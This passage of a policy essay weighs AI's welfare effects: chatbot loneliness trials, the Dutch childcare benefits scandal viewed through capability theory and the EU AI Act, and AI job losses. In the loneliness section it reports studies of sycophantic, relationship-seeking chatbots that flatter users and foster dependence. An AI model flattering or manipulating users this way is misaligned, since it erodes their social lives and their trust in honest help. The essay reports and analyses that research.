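Other observational results are more favourable. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later.

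The randomised trials don't show that ordinary chatbot use makes people much lonelier. The observational studies are more worrying, but lonely people seek out chatbots, which would produce much of the same pattern even if chatbots did no harm. The strongest evidence of harm is the small effect in the deactivation trial, among people who weren't using chatbots for company. An average can also hide severe harm to a few people, such as the deaths alleged in lawsuits against OpenAI.

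### How much harm would cancel the benefit?

This harm can be compared with the consumer surplus using the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. The UK Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000, or about $17,000. A surplus of $172 billion across 115 million users is about $1,500 per user per year, or about 0.09 WELLBYs. If chatbots lowered each user's life satisfaction by about 0.09 points for a year, the loss would cancel the whole surplus.

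This calculation is only an illustration, and it makes several assumptions:

- A year of access is worth 12 times as much as a month. Someone might manage a month without AI but demand far more to give it up for a year.
- The British price applies to Americans. Incomes are higher in the United States, which would raise the dollar price of a point and lower the break-even loss.
- Users did not allow for loneliness when they answered the survey. If they did, subtracting it counts it twice.
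- The 0.09 points are a side effect, separate from the benefits. A life satisfaction survey would normally pick up the benefits as well, and if overall satisfaction still fell, chatbots would be doing net harm on that measure however small the fall.
- Dollars and points count equally whoever gains or loses them, and nobody except the user is affected.

The next table changes one number at a time. The $21,000 price is the Treasury's value updated to 2024. The $195,000 price is based on the much smaller effect of income on satisfaction that Layard and colleagues assumed in their lockdown study.

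| Change to the calculation | Value per user per year | Price per WELLBY | Break-even loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,494 | $17,000 | 0.09 |
| Offers capped at $200 | $780 | $17,000 | 0.05 |
| Offers capped at $1,000 | $2,400 | $17,000 | 0.14 |
| Updated Treasury price | $1,494 | $21,000 | 0.07 |
| Smaller effect of income | $1,494 | $195,000 | 0.008 |
| Median user instead of the mean | $138 | $17,000 | 0.008 |

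The last row matters most for policy. A few enthusiasts receive most of the consumer surplus, while any loss of human contact could be spread much more evenly among users. In that case, chatbots could produce a large total gain and still leave most users slightly worse off.

It is hard to say whether the real loss is near 0.09 points, because Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness and thriving rather than life satisfaction. Suppose that using AI adds as much loneliness as giving it up removed, 0.10 standard deviations. That would lower life satisfaction by 0.09 points only if a full standard deviation of loneliness lowered it by about 0.9 points. An effect that large seems high, since Layard and colleagues estimate that unemployment lowers the life satisfaction of the person who loses the job by 0.7 points. It is still possible, because a standard deviation is a big difference, separating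 an average person from someone lonelier than five people in six.

The lack of a significant change in broader wellbeing doesn't rule out a loss of this size. The trial was designed to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. If life satisfaction varies between people with a standard deviation of 2 points, that effect is 0.6 points, nearly seven times the break-even loss of 0.09 points. A simple trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.09-point difference, though measuring everyone's life satisfaction beforehand would reduce that number.

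At the follow-up two weeks after the break, broader wellbeing was 0.065 standard deviations higher in the group that had given up AI. The reported p-value implies a 95% range from about −0.06 to +0.19. In terms of life satisfaction, AI use could be lowering people's scores by almost 0.4 points or raising them by about 0.13. The trial therefore can't rule out either the full loss or the full benefit in the break-even calculation.

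### Why people might value what makes them lonelier

Some users may choose to give up some social contact for other benefits. A person who saves hours of work each week might accept seeing colleagues a little less, and a regulator would need a good reason to override that choice. On a desire theory of wellbeing, this person may be better off despite being lonelier.

But people can only make that trade if they notice what they're giving up. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet sees the time saved, but not the conversation they would otherwise have had with a colleague. The colleague loses that conversation too, and no survey of how much the user values ChatGPT includes the colleague's loss. People may also want a chatbot partly because everyone around them has one. A worker might demand $500 to be the only person in the office without AI, yet be content if the whole office stopped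 using it.

People can also keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this in trials with 3,534 UK adults. They altered a model's internal activity to make it warmer and more relationship-seeking, or colder and more formal. People at first rated the warmer versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging, but the gap shrank to 4 points after 20 conversations over a month. During that month, users of the warmer versions became sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future. The warmer versions did not improve their emotional or social health. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

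Users may also choose a chatbot for how it makes them feel in the moment. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans that compared a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed whatever users thought, with a neutral one. Users of the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. In a separate test, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best.

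These results don't show that people's choices are always a poor guide. In the British Columbia trial, the students who texted another person benefited most and were also the most likely to continue afterwards. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the Replika trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. Researchers could test the problem more directly by asking people to put a price on chatbots before and after a break from them. If valuations fell after the break, the first ones would probably have overstated the chatbots' worth.

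Defenders of consumer surplus can reply that wellbeing surveys miss benefits that users recognise. A loneliness questionnaire doesn't record whether someone finally understood their medical results or finished a difficult application. Even a broad question about life satisfaction may not be sensitive enough to detect many small conveniences. This is a fair objection to treating the deactivation trial as a verdict on chatbots, especially as the trial left out the users who value them most. The objection is weaker for companionship, because surveys directly measure the benefit those users seek.

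Surveys can miss harms as well. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) points out that someone who talks to a chatbot every day might not feel lonely, yet might gradually lose the ability to connect with other people. Two-week and four-week trials are too short to detect that loss.

Regulators have options besides keeping or banning chatbots, so trials that compare different designs are more useful. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated warm, relationship-seeking chatbots no more helpful than formal ones. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in how well sycophantic and neutral chatbots provided information and practical advice. Companies could therefore probably make chatbots less clingy and flattering without losing much of the practical help that seems to account for most of their value.

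## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and capabilities

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the state treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over minor mistakes or none at all. A self-learning algorithm helped officials decide whom to check. Many families suffered severely, whereas the possible harm from everyday chatbots is slight and spread over millions of users. National totals barely reflect the harm to these families, but a measure based on capabilities, the real opportunities people have, shows it clearly.

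### Harsh rules for small mistakes

The Netherlands reimburses between a third and 96% of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, with the highest rates for the poorest. About 583,000 households receive the benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax authority pays in advance and settles the exact amount later. Van Nispen (2024), presenting the findings of a parliamentary inquiry as its chair, explained that parents had to estimate their own income. The law therefore placed a large financial risk on them.

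In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused. *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), an earlier inquiry report by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer), summarises the cabinet's reasoning that the tax authority had so many payments to make that it had to work like a machine, and that exceptions would put sand in the gears.

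The "all or nothing" rule cost families the most. Suppose a family has childcare costs of €20,000 and the state reimburses 90%, or €18,000. The family should pay the other €2,000 but pays only €1,500. Under a proportional rule, the state would reimburse 90% of the €19,500 actually paid and reclaim €450. Under all or nothing, it would reclaim the full €18,000. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a missing signature could have the same result.

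Officials also made the debts harder to repay. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, they recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, and the parent could no longer pay in instalments. The tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it an incentive to reclaim as much as possible. Judges upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, although the 2020 Tweede Kamer inquiry found that the law had never strictly required it.

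### What the algorithm did

On April 21, 2013, a television programme reported on benefit fraud by a criminal gang, which had registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of van Nispen's inquiry, describes how the tax authority responded by rushing out a "risk classification model". Staff finished developing the model, tested it and put it into use in one long weekend, April 27 to 30. They chose its indicators from experience, without first testing statistically whether these predicted fraud.

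The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare centre, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 1. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, without seeing which indicators had raised the score. A high score could delay payment and lead to a request for documents, but it did not show that a parent owed anything.

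One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, confirmed its use from at least March 2016 until October 2018, when the tax authority removed it because it no longer improved the predictions. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score but could not produce a high score alone, and the model ignored any second nationality held by Dutch citizens. The data protection authority still judged the indicator discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. Amnesty International calls the indicator's use racial profiling.

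Officials also used nationality without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. A separate rule flagged anyone claiming more than €20,000 a year, mostly poor parents, because they receive the largest benefits. The 2024 Tweede Kamer inquiry reports that about 82% of the group ranked highest under this rule had a family income below €20,000, compared with 7% of other applicants. In the same group, 87% were single, compared with 14% of other applicants, and about 21% were not Dutch, compared with under 5%.

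The model therefore affected who came under suspicion, while the law and how officials read it determined how much a suspected family lost. In the severity formula at the start, the model raised the probability of harm for some groups and the all-or-nothing rule multiplied the loss. If repayment had been proportional, a biased model would still have been unjust, but the family in the example would have owed €450.

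Nobody knows exactly how many families were harmed because of the model. The inquiry could not reconstruct how it worked because the finance ministry did not supply the model, its inputs or its results. One employee told the data protection authority that officials reviewed the top 100 applications each month. At that rate, the model would have selected fewer than 8,000 applications before the courts ended the all-or-nothing approach, far below the number of parents the state has compensated. But the tax authority also said it checked nearly every application scoring above 0.8, so the total may have been higher. Officials also passed risk scores to fraud teams that investigated whole groups of parents.

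The first large repayment demands date from 2008 to 2010, before the model existed. Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. An AI regulator that banned the model would have removed one source of discrimination but left the most destructive rule in place.

### What families lost and what the state has paid

Parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros at once. Some lost their jobs or homes, and others became ill or divorced. When parents asked which document was missing, officials often refused to tell them. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 2,000 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed in care. It compared these families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made such placements more likely, though the scandal may still have been decisive for some families.

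The 2020 inquiry concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government promised every wronged parent at least €30,000 before resigning in January 2021.

More than 69,000 parents applied, and officials had assessed nearly all of them by the end of 2025. According to the government's answers to senate questions (Eerste Kamer, 2026), compensation by then totaled just over €1.7 billion, or €40,400 per wronged parent, which implies about 42,000 wronged parents. About 60% received the minimum, so the rest received an average of about €56,000.

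These figures leave out some claims for additional damage, which the government is still settling. In a July 2026 letter, the Dutch finance ministry also acknowledged questions in parliament about press reports that some parents may have received too much (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). A flat €30,000 will exceed some parents' financial losses and fall far short of others'. But it spared parents who had already spent years assembling evidence from having to prove their exact losses.

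### How little a national total registers

GDP does not count the repayments, because a family that returns €18,000 transfers money without changing production. If each of the 42,000 parents had also lost €10,000 of earnings in one year, output would have fallen by €420 million, about 0.04% of a Dutch economy worth roughly €1 trillion. The work of debt collectors, lawyers and compensation officials would have offset part of that fall.

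A count of deaths leaves out the debts, evictions and divorces. To count a parent's suicide, an investigator would have to show that the tax authority's decision had caused it. Even a series of such deaths would fall outside California's single-incident threshold.

The damage would also barely show in average life satisfaction. If each wronged parent's score fell by 2 points, nearly three times the personal effect of unemployment estimated by Layard and colleagues, the average across about 14 million Dutch adults would fall by 0.006 points. Under the assumptions of the invented example at the start, statisticians would need nearly 900,000 respondents in each of two surveys to detect that fall.

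The problem here lies more with the national average than with life satisfaction itself. An analyst who knew which families to survey would find a loss of 84,000 WELLBYs a year, worth about £1.1 billion at the UK Treasury's price per WELLBY. But the total would be the same if every adult's life satisfaction fell by 0.006 points, which hardly anyone would notice. Distributional weights can make the families' loss count for more, but they still treat it as a loss of satisfaction.

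### Resources, achievements and real opportunities

Amartya Sen's capability approach separates three things that other measures often treat as one. Resources are what a person has, such as income or a legal right to appeal. Achievements, which Sen calls functionings, are what the person does or is, such as having a job or being well fed. Capabilities are the achievements open to the person, whether or not they choose them.

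Sen's best-known example compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both are undernourished, so a measure of achievements treats them alike. A measure of capabilities counts only the starving person as deprived, because the person who is fasting could eat.

People also differ in what they can do with the same resources. A bicycle helps someone get around if they can ride it, the roads are usable, and local custom allows them to cycle. Sen calls these differences conversion factors. They may be personal (such as a disability), social (such as discrimination), or environmental (such as climate).

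In simplified form, Sen's definition is:

**capabilities of person i = all f(x), where x is in Xᵢ and f is in Fᵢ**

Here Xᵢ contains every bundle of resources the person could obtain, and Fᵢ contains every way the person could use them. Each f(x) is one possible way of living. A person can lose capabilities if either set shrinks.

The tax authority reduced a family's resources when it reclaimed €18,000. It also made the remaining resources less useful when it called a parent a fraudster and refused to explain the accusation. Every parent had the right to appeal, but a parent who did not know which document was missing could hardly use that right. Compensation restores money and can pay off debts, but it does much less for a marriage that has ended or a childhood spent in poverty.

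### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen never fixed a complete list of important capabilities. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum did, and argues that a just society must secure ten for everyone:

- **Life:** living a life of normal length
- **Bodily health:** good health, adequate food and shelter
- **Bodily integrity:** moving freely, being safe from violence and making one's own reproductive choices
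- **Senses, imagination and thought:** education, free expression and religious practice
- **Emotions:** loving and grieving without overwhelming fear
- **Practical reason:** forming a view of the good life and planning one's own
- **Affiliation:** living with others, with self-respect and without discrimination
- **Other species:** living with concern for animals, plants and nature
- **Play:** laughing and enjoying recreation
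- **Control over one's environment:** taking part in politics, holding property and seeking work on equal terms

Each capability has a threshold, a minimum level that a government owes every person. Nussbaum leaves the exact levels to each country's courts and legislature. More of one capability cannot make up for falling below the threshold in another, so good schools do not excuse a government that lets people go homeless. The thresholds apply to individuals, so rising national prosperity cannot make up for a family falling below one.

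Take a single mother on a low income whom the tax authority orders to repay €18,000 immediately. She can't pay her rent and loses her home, so she falls below the threshold for bodily health. She can't plan, because officials won't tell her what she did wrong or when the case will end. The fraud label damages her standing with others, and if she was suspected partly because of her nationality, she has also suffered discrimination. The state has taken her money without a fair hearing, which reduces her control over her environment. Play is also affected. In a text printed in the report of the 2024 Tweede Kamer inquiry, victims list birthdays and Eid al-Fitr among the celebrations they went without.

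This is a much fuller description of the harm than a count of euros or satisfaction points. It also suggests different remedies for different losses, such as housing, an apology, legal help and an end to the use of nationality. But a regulator cannot use the list to judge whether this woman's case is twice or ten times as serious as someone else's.

### When people stop expecting more

Surveys have another weakness when people have long lived with deprivation. Some lower their hopes to match what they think they can get, and philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. Such people may report contentment because wanting more has become painful or pointless.

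Sen's evidence includes a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Women in the region were not known to be healthier than men, and widows were among its poorest residents. Sen concluded that the widows had come to regard poor health as normal. This is good evidence that people can misjudge their condition, but one survey in extreme circumstances doesn't show how common the problem is in a rich country today.

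A wronged Dutch parent might adapt in a similar way. Suppose she moves to a smaller home, gives up on returning to work, and stops claiming benefits because she fears another repayment demand. If she rates her life at 7 again after five years, the WELLBY calculation records a full recovery, while a capability measure still records fewer opportunities for work, housing and public support.

However, since people don't get used to unemployment, a satisfaction survey would probably detect much of the damage in cases like hers. Resignation is also hard to distinguish from a sensible change of mind. Someone who gives up a stressful career after losing a job may have learned to live with less, or discovered the career was making them miserable. An official who dismissed every contented answer as adaptation would be ignoring what people say about their own lives.

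### Objections to the approach

Critics question a philosopher's authority to write one list of capabilities for everyone. Nussbaum replies that her list is short, open to revision and deliberately general, so people with different religions and ways of life can accept it for their own reasons. Sen prefers each society to choose its own list through public debate, which gives the choice more legitimacy but protects unpopular minorities less. Dutch politicians and journalists, for example, spent years demanding tougher action on benefit fraud, and a list drawn up at the time might have given little weight to claimants' right to a fair hearing.

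Opportunities are also difficult to observe. Statisticians can count the people who vote, but they can't directly count those who could have voted and chose not to. Most studies therefore measure achievements and treat large gaps between groups as signs of unequal opportunity. If parents of one nationality rarely win appeals, for example, something may be obstructing them. Researchers can also ask people about their opportunities. In ICECAP-A, a British questionnaire for health research, adults report how far they are able to feel settled and secure, be independent, and have love, friendship and support, among other things. Researchers convert the answers into a score from 0 to 1, using weights from a survey of the public. This makes capabilities about as easy to measure as life satisfaction, but here too, people who have adapted to hardship may understate what they lack.

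A government that can't secure every capability for everyone has to choose between them. Nussbaum calls such choices tragic because the government wrongs someone whichever threshold it fails to meet, and she argues that it should work to prevent the same choice from arising again. This is a useful reminder that the better option can still be unjust, but it gives little help to a regulator who must decide this week whether to investigate a biased benefits system or an unsafe medical chatbot. Sen accepts incomplete rankings. If one policy is at least as good as another for every capability and better for some, it ranks higher however the capabilities are weighted. If neither policy meets that test, officials have to argue openly about priorities.

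Fighting fraud protected public money, and the Bulgarian gang showed that some fraud was real. But Dutch officials could have spared honest parents most of the harm and still pursued criminals if they had used proportional repayment, allowed instalments and explained each decision clearly. The difficult trade-off was between checking applications before payment, which delays money that poor families need, and checking afterwards, which leaves them with debts.

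The capabilities approach can also seem paternalistic, since an expert's list might override what people want. It partly avoids this because nobody has to use the opportunities it protects. Nussbaum makes an exception for children, whom the state may require to attend school so that they have more choices as adults. Some paternalism remains in public spending, because citizens who would rather have the cash are still taxed to fund libraries and legal aid. Defenders can say the same of any public service, but they still need a reason to fund one capability before another.

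### What EU law protects

European law rarely mentions capabilities, but its fundamental rights protect many of the same things. The EU's Charter includes rights to privacy, property, non-discrimination, social assistance and access to a court. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies these rights to AI in three ways that matter here.

First, it lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The Dutch model would very probably count as high-risk today. A developer can argue that a system is exempt because it performs only a minor preparatory task, but that exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data and make human oversight possible.

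Second, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses such a system. The assessment must describe whom the system will affect, how it might harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The tax authority did nothing comparable during its long weekend in 2013. An assessment might have exposed the nationality indicator, and perhaps the lack of any explanation for a high score. It would have helped less with the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which would have applied no matter who or what selected the family.

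Amendments to the EU AI Act in 2026 kept benefits systems on the high-risk list but postponed the duties for listed uses, including the impact assessment, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance, unless they change the design significantly. A model like the Dutch one could therefore operate for several more years without these safeguards, though data protection and discrimination law already apply to it.

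Third, the Act defines systemic risk for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind major chatbots. The definition covers large-scale negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, so it can include harms that California's law leaves out. The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The code of practice that companies can follow focuses on the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which companies must examine. They must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights. The Dutch model had a single purpose, so it would not fall under this part of the Act.

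### Where rights and capabilities differ

A state can violate a right without reducing anyone's opportunities. Suppose officials check a Ghanaian parent because of her nationality, find nothing wrong and pay her on time. She loses almost no capability, but they have still discriminated against her. A regulator who looked only at capabilities might consider the case trivial until the checks became frequent enough to discourage people from applying.

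People can also lose capabilities when nobody has broken the law. For years, judges treated the all-or-nothing rule as lawful, so parents who owed €18,000 because of a small error had no legal remedy. A capability measure would have recorded their loss from the first eviction, whatever the courts decided.

A right gives a person a claim against a particular party, and a court can order that party to act. Capabilities come in degrees, which makes them more useful for comparing harms and deciding how much help people need, but they do not establish who must provide it. Nussbaum brings the two closer together by arguing that constitutions should guarantee her ten capabilities as rights. An AI regulator could probably best use rights to decide what no system may do and capabilities to assess how much damage a system has done.

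### Judging AI by what people can do

The UN Development Programme applies Sen's ideas to whole countries. Its 2025 Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*, argues that the effects of AI depend on decisions by people and governments, and that those decisions should aim to expand what people can do. It recommends investing in education and health, directing innovation at human needs, and building an economy in which AI complements workers. Half the respondents to its international survey thought AI could automate their job, while six in ten expected it to improve their employment prospects by creating new opportunities.

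Those answers reveal people's hopes and fears rather than their opportunities. A worker may expect AI to create jobs and still lack the training or internet connection to get one. The report's main statistic, the Human Development Index, combines life expectancy, education and income into one national figure. It is broader than GDP, but the Dutch scandal would not have shown up in it, or in average life satisfaction, because too few families were involved to move a national average.

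Fourie (2025), in *Beyond Risk*, proposes a method for assessing individual AI systems. Fourie objects that the EU's AI Act concentrates on risks and has no mechanism for weighing benefits to society alongside them. The alternative is to judge a system by its effect on freedom, divided into capability (the internal conditions that let people act) and opportunity (the external conditions). Sen's own term covers both. Fourie draws 14 areas of life from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, including health, housing, employment, equality and government, and scores each one:

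**score = significance (−2 to +2) × scale (1 to 5) × likelihood (1 to 5)**

The scale score runs from 1, if the system affects fewer than 10,000 people, to 5, if it affects more than 10 million. Adding the scores for all 14 areas gives the system's total.

A severe and almost certain harm in one area to the 42,000 wronged Dutch parents would score −2 × 2 × 5 = −20. If the same system brought a moderate and almost certain benefit to 2 million other people, that would score +1 × 4 × 5 = +20, and the total would be zero. The benefits system could then appear harmless overall even though it had ruined thousands of families. Fourie's scale reduces this problem because multiplying the number of people by ten adds only one point, so a large majority outweighs a small minority by much less than it would in a simple sum.

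Fourie warns against treating the total as an objective measurement and advises policymakers to examine each area separately. Independent experts, the system's developers and the people it affects would each complete the assessment on their own, and large disagreements would prompt further investigation. Comparing their assessments may be the most useful part of the proposal. In 2013, tax officials might have given their model a good score for protecting public money, while parents who had lost their benefits without explanation would have scored it very differently. That gap would have given the government a reason to investigate years before it resigned.

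## AI job losses and who bears them

As in the Dutch scandal, a minority bears most of the harm from AI job losses, so it barely shows in national totals. But many other people gain from the same technology, and a regulator has to decide whether their gains make up for the losses.

### What the US figures show

US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to the Associated Press's *November jobs report* (2026). This can happen because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the workforce shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier.

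AI explains only a small part of this, at least by the most direct count. Goldman Sachs economists found that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. The same economists estimate that since 2022, construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the wider construction trend would imply.

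Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, explains why AI's net effect on jobs can't be found by subtracting the layoff count from the construction figure, which would give a gain of 111,000. The layoff count leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill. The construction figure is an estimate, and the work ends when the building is finished. In June, Goldman's model put AI's net effect at a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects.

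Companies' stated reasons for layoffs are also unreliable. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 that October. AI did not become less capable in between, so the count probably depends on a few large announcements and on how companies like to explain their layoffs. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, co-written by a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, suggests that some companies are reversing pandemic over-hiring or freeing up cash to invest in AI. When companies cut jobs to fund AI investment, people still lose their jobs because of AI, even though no software takes over their work.

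### Fewer first jobs

The clearest sign of harm is among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no widespread job losses in payroll records covering at least 3.5 million US employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of laying more off, which a count of layoffs would miss.

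Other causes may account for part of the gap. SIEPR cites two studies that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

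Two studies of graduates can both be right, though their findings seem to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at all recent graduates and found no spike in unemployment in the summer of 2026. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but is not unemployed, and losses in a few subjects barely change the average for all graduates.

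Padilla reports in *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs* that the state's new tracker at first found no rise in unemployment claims from occupations highly exposed to AI. But people generally need a work history to claim, so these figures also miss graduates who never get a first job.

Older workers seem to suffer more when they do lose a job. Goldman found that those aged 35 and over are worst affected, and that finding new work takes about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

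Researchers agree less about pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI has cost 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year in wages, or about $4,800 each. It finds the largest effects among the lowest earners and no significant effect among the highest. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment changed while base pay held steady. Low-paid workers' wages had also risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so their growth might have slowed after 2023 even without AI.

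*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review by the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank sceptical of new regulation, concludes that the evidence gives little support to rules that assume widespread job displacement. That is a fair reading of the overall figures, but it doesn't settle whether smaller, concentrated losses are serious.

### An AI economy inside the economy

AI output is growing very fast but has had only a small effect on GDP. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) take the electricity that US data centres use, convert it into hours of AI chip use, and value those hours at rental prices. By this method, spending on AI computing reached $219 billion in 2025, about 2.4 times the 2024 figure.

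They then adjust for quality. The price of AI output at a fixed level of benchmark performance fell by about 97% a year, or 94% after allowing for models' longer answers. At the 94% rate, a dollar bought about 16 times as much as a year earlier. Multiplying 2.4 by 16 gives roughly 39-fold growth in the output of AI models in use. Output from training new models grew more slowly, but the combined total still rose by more than 2,000% a year in both 2024 and 2025.

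Little of this is counted in GDP, partly because businesses buy much AI output as an input. When a law firm pays for AI research, GDP counts the legal advice the firm sells but doesn't count the research separately. Prices also fall almost as fast as quality-adjusted output grows, so revenue rises far more slowly than output. Free use brings in no revenue, and *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites 15.5 million paying ChatGPT subscribers against 400 million weekly users.

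Korinek and McKelvey propose a separate set of accounts that treats AI as an island trading with the human economy. The island imports electricity and human labour, exports AI services, and invests by training new models. Its GDP is its final output minus its imports. For 2025, in billions of dollars:

**AI GDP = 110 (training) + 164 (AI services) − 12 (electricity) − 11 (labour) = 251**

This is less than 1% of US GDP. But at 2023 prices, after adjusting for quality, the island's 2025 output is $31 trillion, about the size of the entire US economy. Few people would say AI was already worth as much to them as everything else they buy. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) makes the general objection that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users, so 2,000% more output need not mean 2,000% more value. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between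 benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. They calculate that even if all the quality gains had passed into final goods, US growth would have been only 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

Their figures are more useful as an early warning about what AI could do to work than as a measure of flourishing.

### How output and household welfare could separate

GDP probably understates what AI does for households at the moment, but the gap could later run the other way.

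Korinek and McKelvey argue that earlier technologies, such as better computer chips, mostly made workers more productive, so the gains still depended on human labour. AI might replace it. Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. AI then raises output to 150 but cuts the workers' share to 35%. Workers receive 52.5, an eighth less than before, while GDP has risen by half. If owners spend their gains on more data centres, GDP counts this as investment even though households consume no more.

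Workers who own shares or have invested pensions would recover some of the loss. How much they recover depends on who owns the AI companies, and GDP doesn't measure ownership.

### What losing a job does to wellbeing

Lost pay explains only part of the damage from unemployment. A 1998 study by Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed the same German men over several years and found that life satisfaction fell much more after job loss than the drop in income could explain. Following the same men rules out the explanation that the unemployed were less cheerful to begin with. A 2009 review by Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of those in work.

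Layard and colleagues' estimate of a 0.7-point fall in life satisfaction also excludes the effect of lost income. To offset that fall with money, someone would need 43% more income than before if Fujiwara's estimate of income's effect on life satisfaction is right, or 33 times their previous income if Layard and colleagues' much smaller estimate is right.

Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for up to 15 years, and reported in 2004 that life satisfaction dropped when people became unemployed, then rose again but did not fully return to its old level, even among those who found new work. Andreas Knabe and Steffen Rätzel later traced much of this lasting effect to fear of losing another job. If they are right, AI could lower the wellbeing of many people who never become unemployed, by making them fear for their jobs.

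The result depends on which kind of wellbeing researchers measure. In another study, Knabe, Rätzel and two colleagues asked Germans to reconstruct their previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives, but they felt about as good on average over the day as people with jobs, because they spent more time on things they enjoyed. A regulator who tracked daily emotion would therefore consider unemployment much less serious than one who tracked life satisfaction would.

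Stigma may cause part of the harm from unemployment. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though they still had no job. Joblessness might therefore hurt less in a future where few people worked. But retired people can usually look back on a career, so this evidence may not apply to a 23-year-old who never started one.

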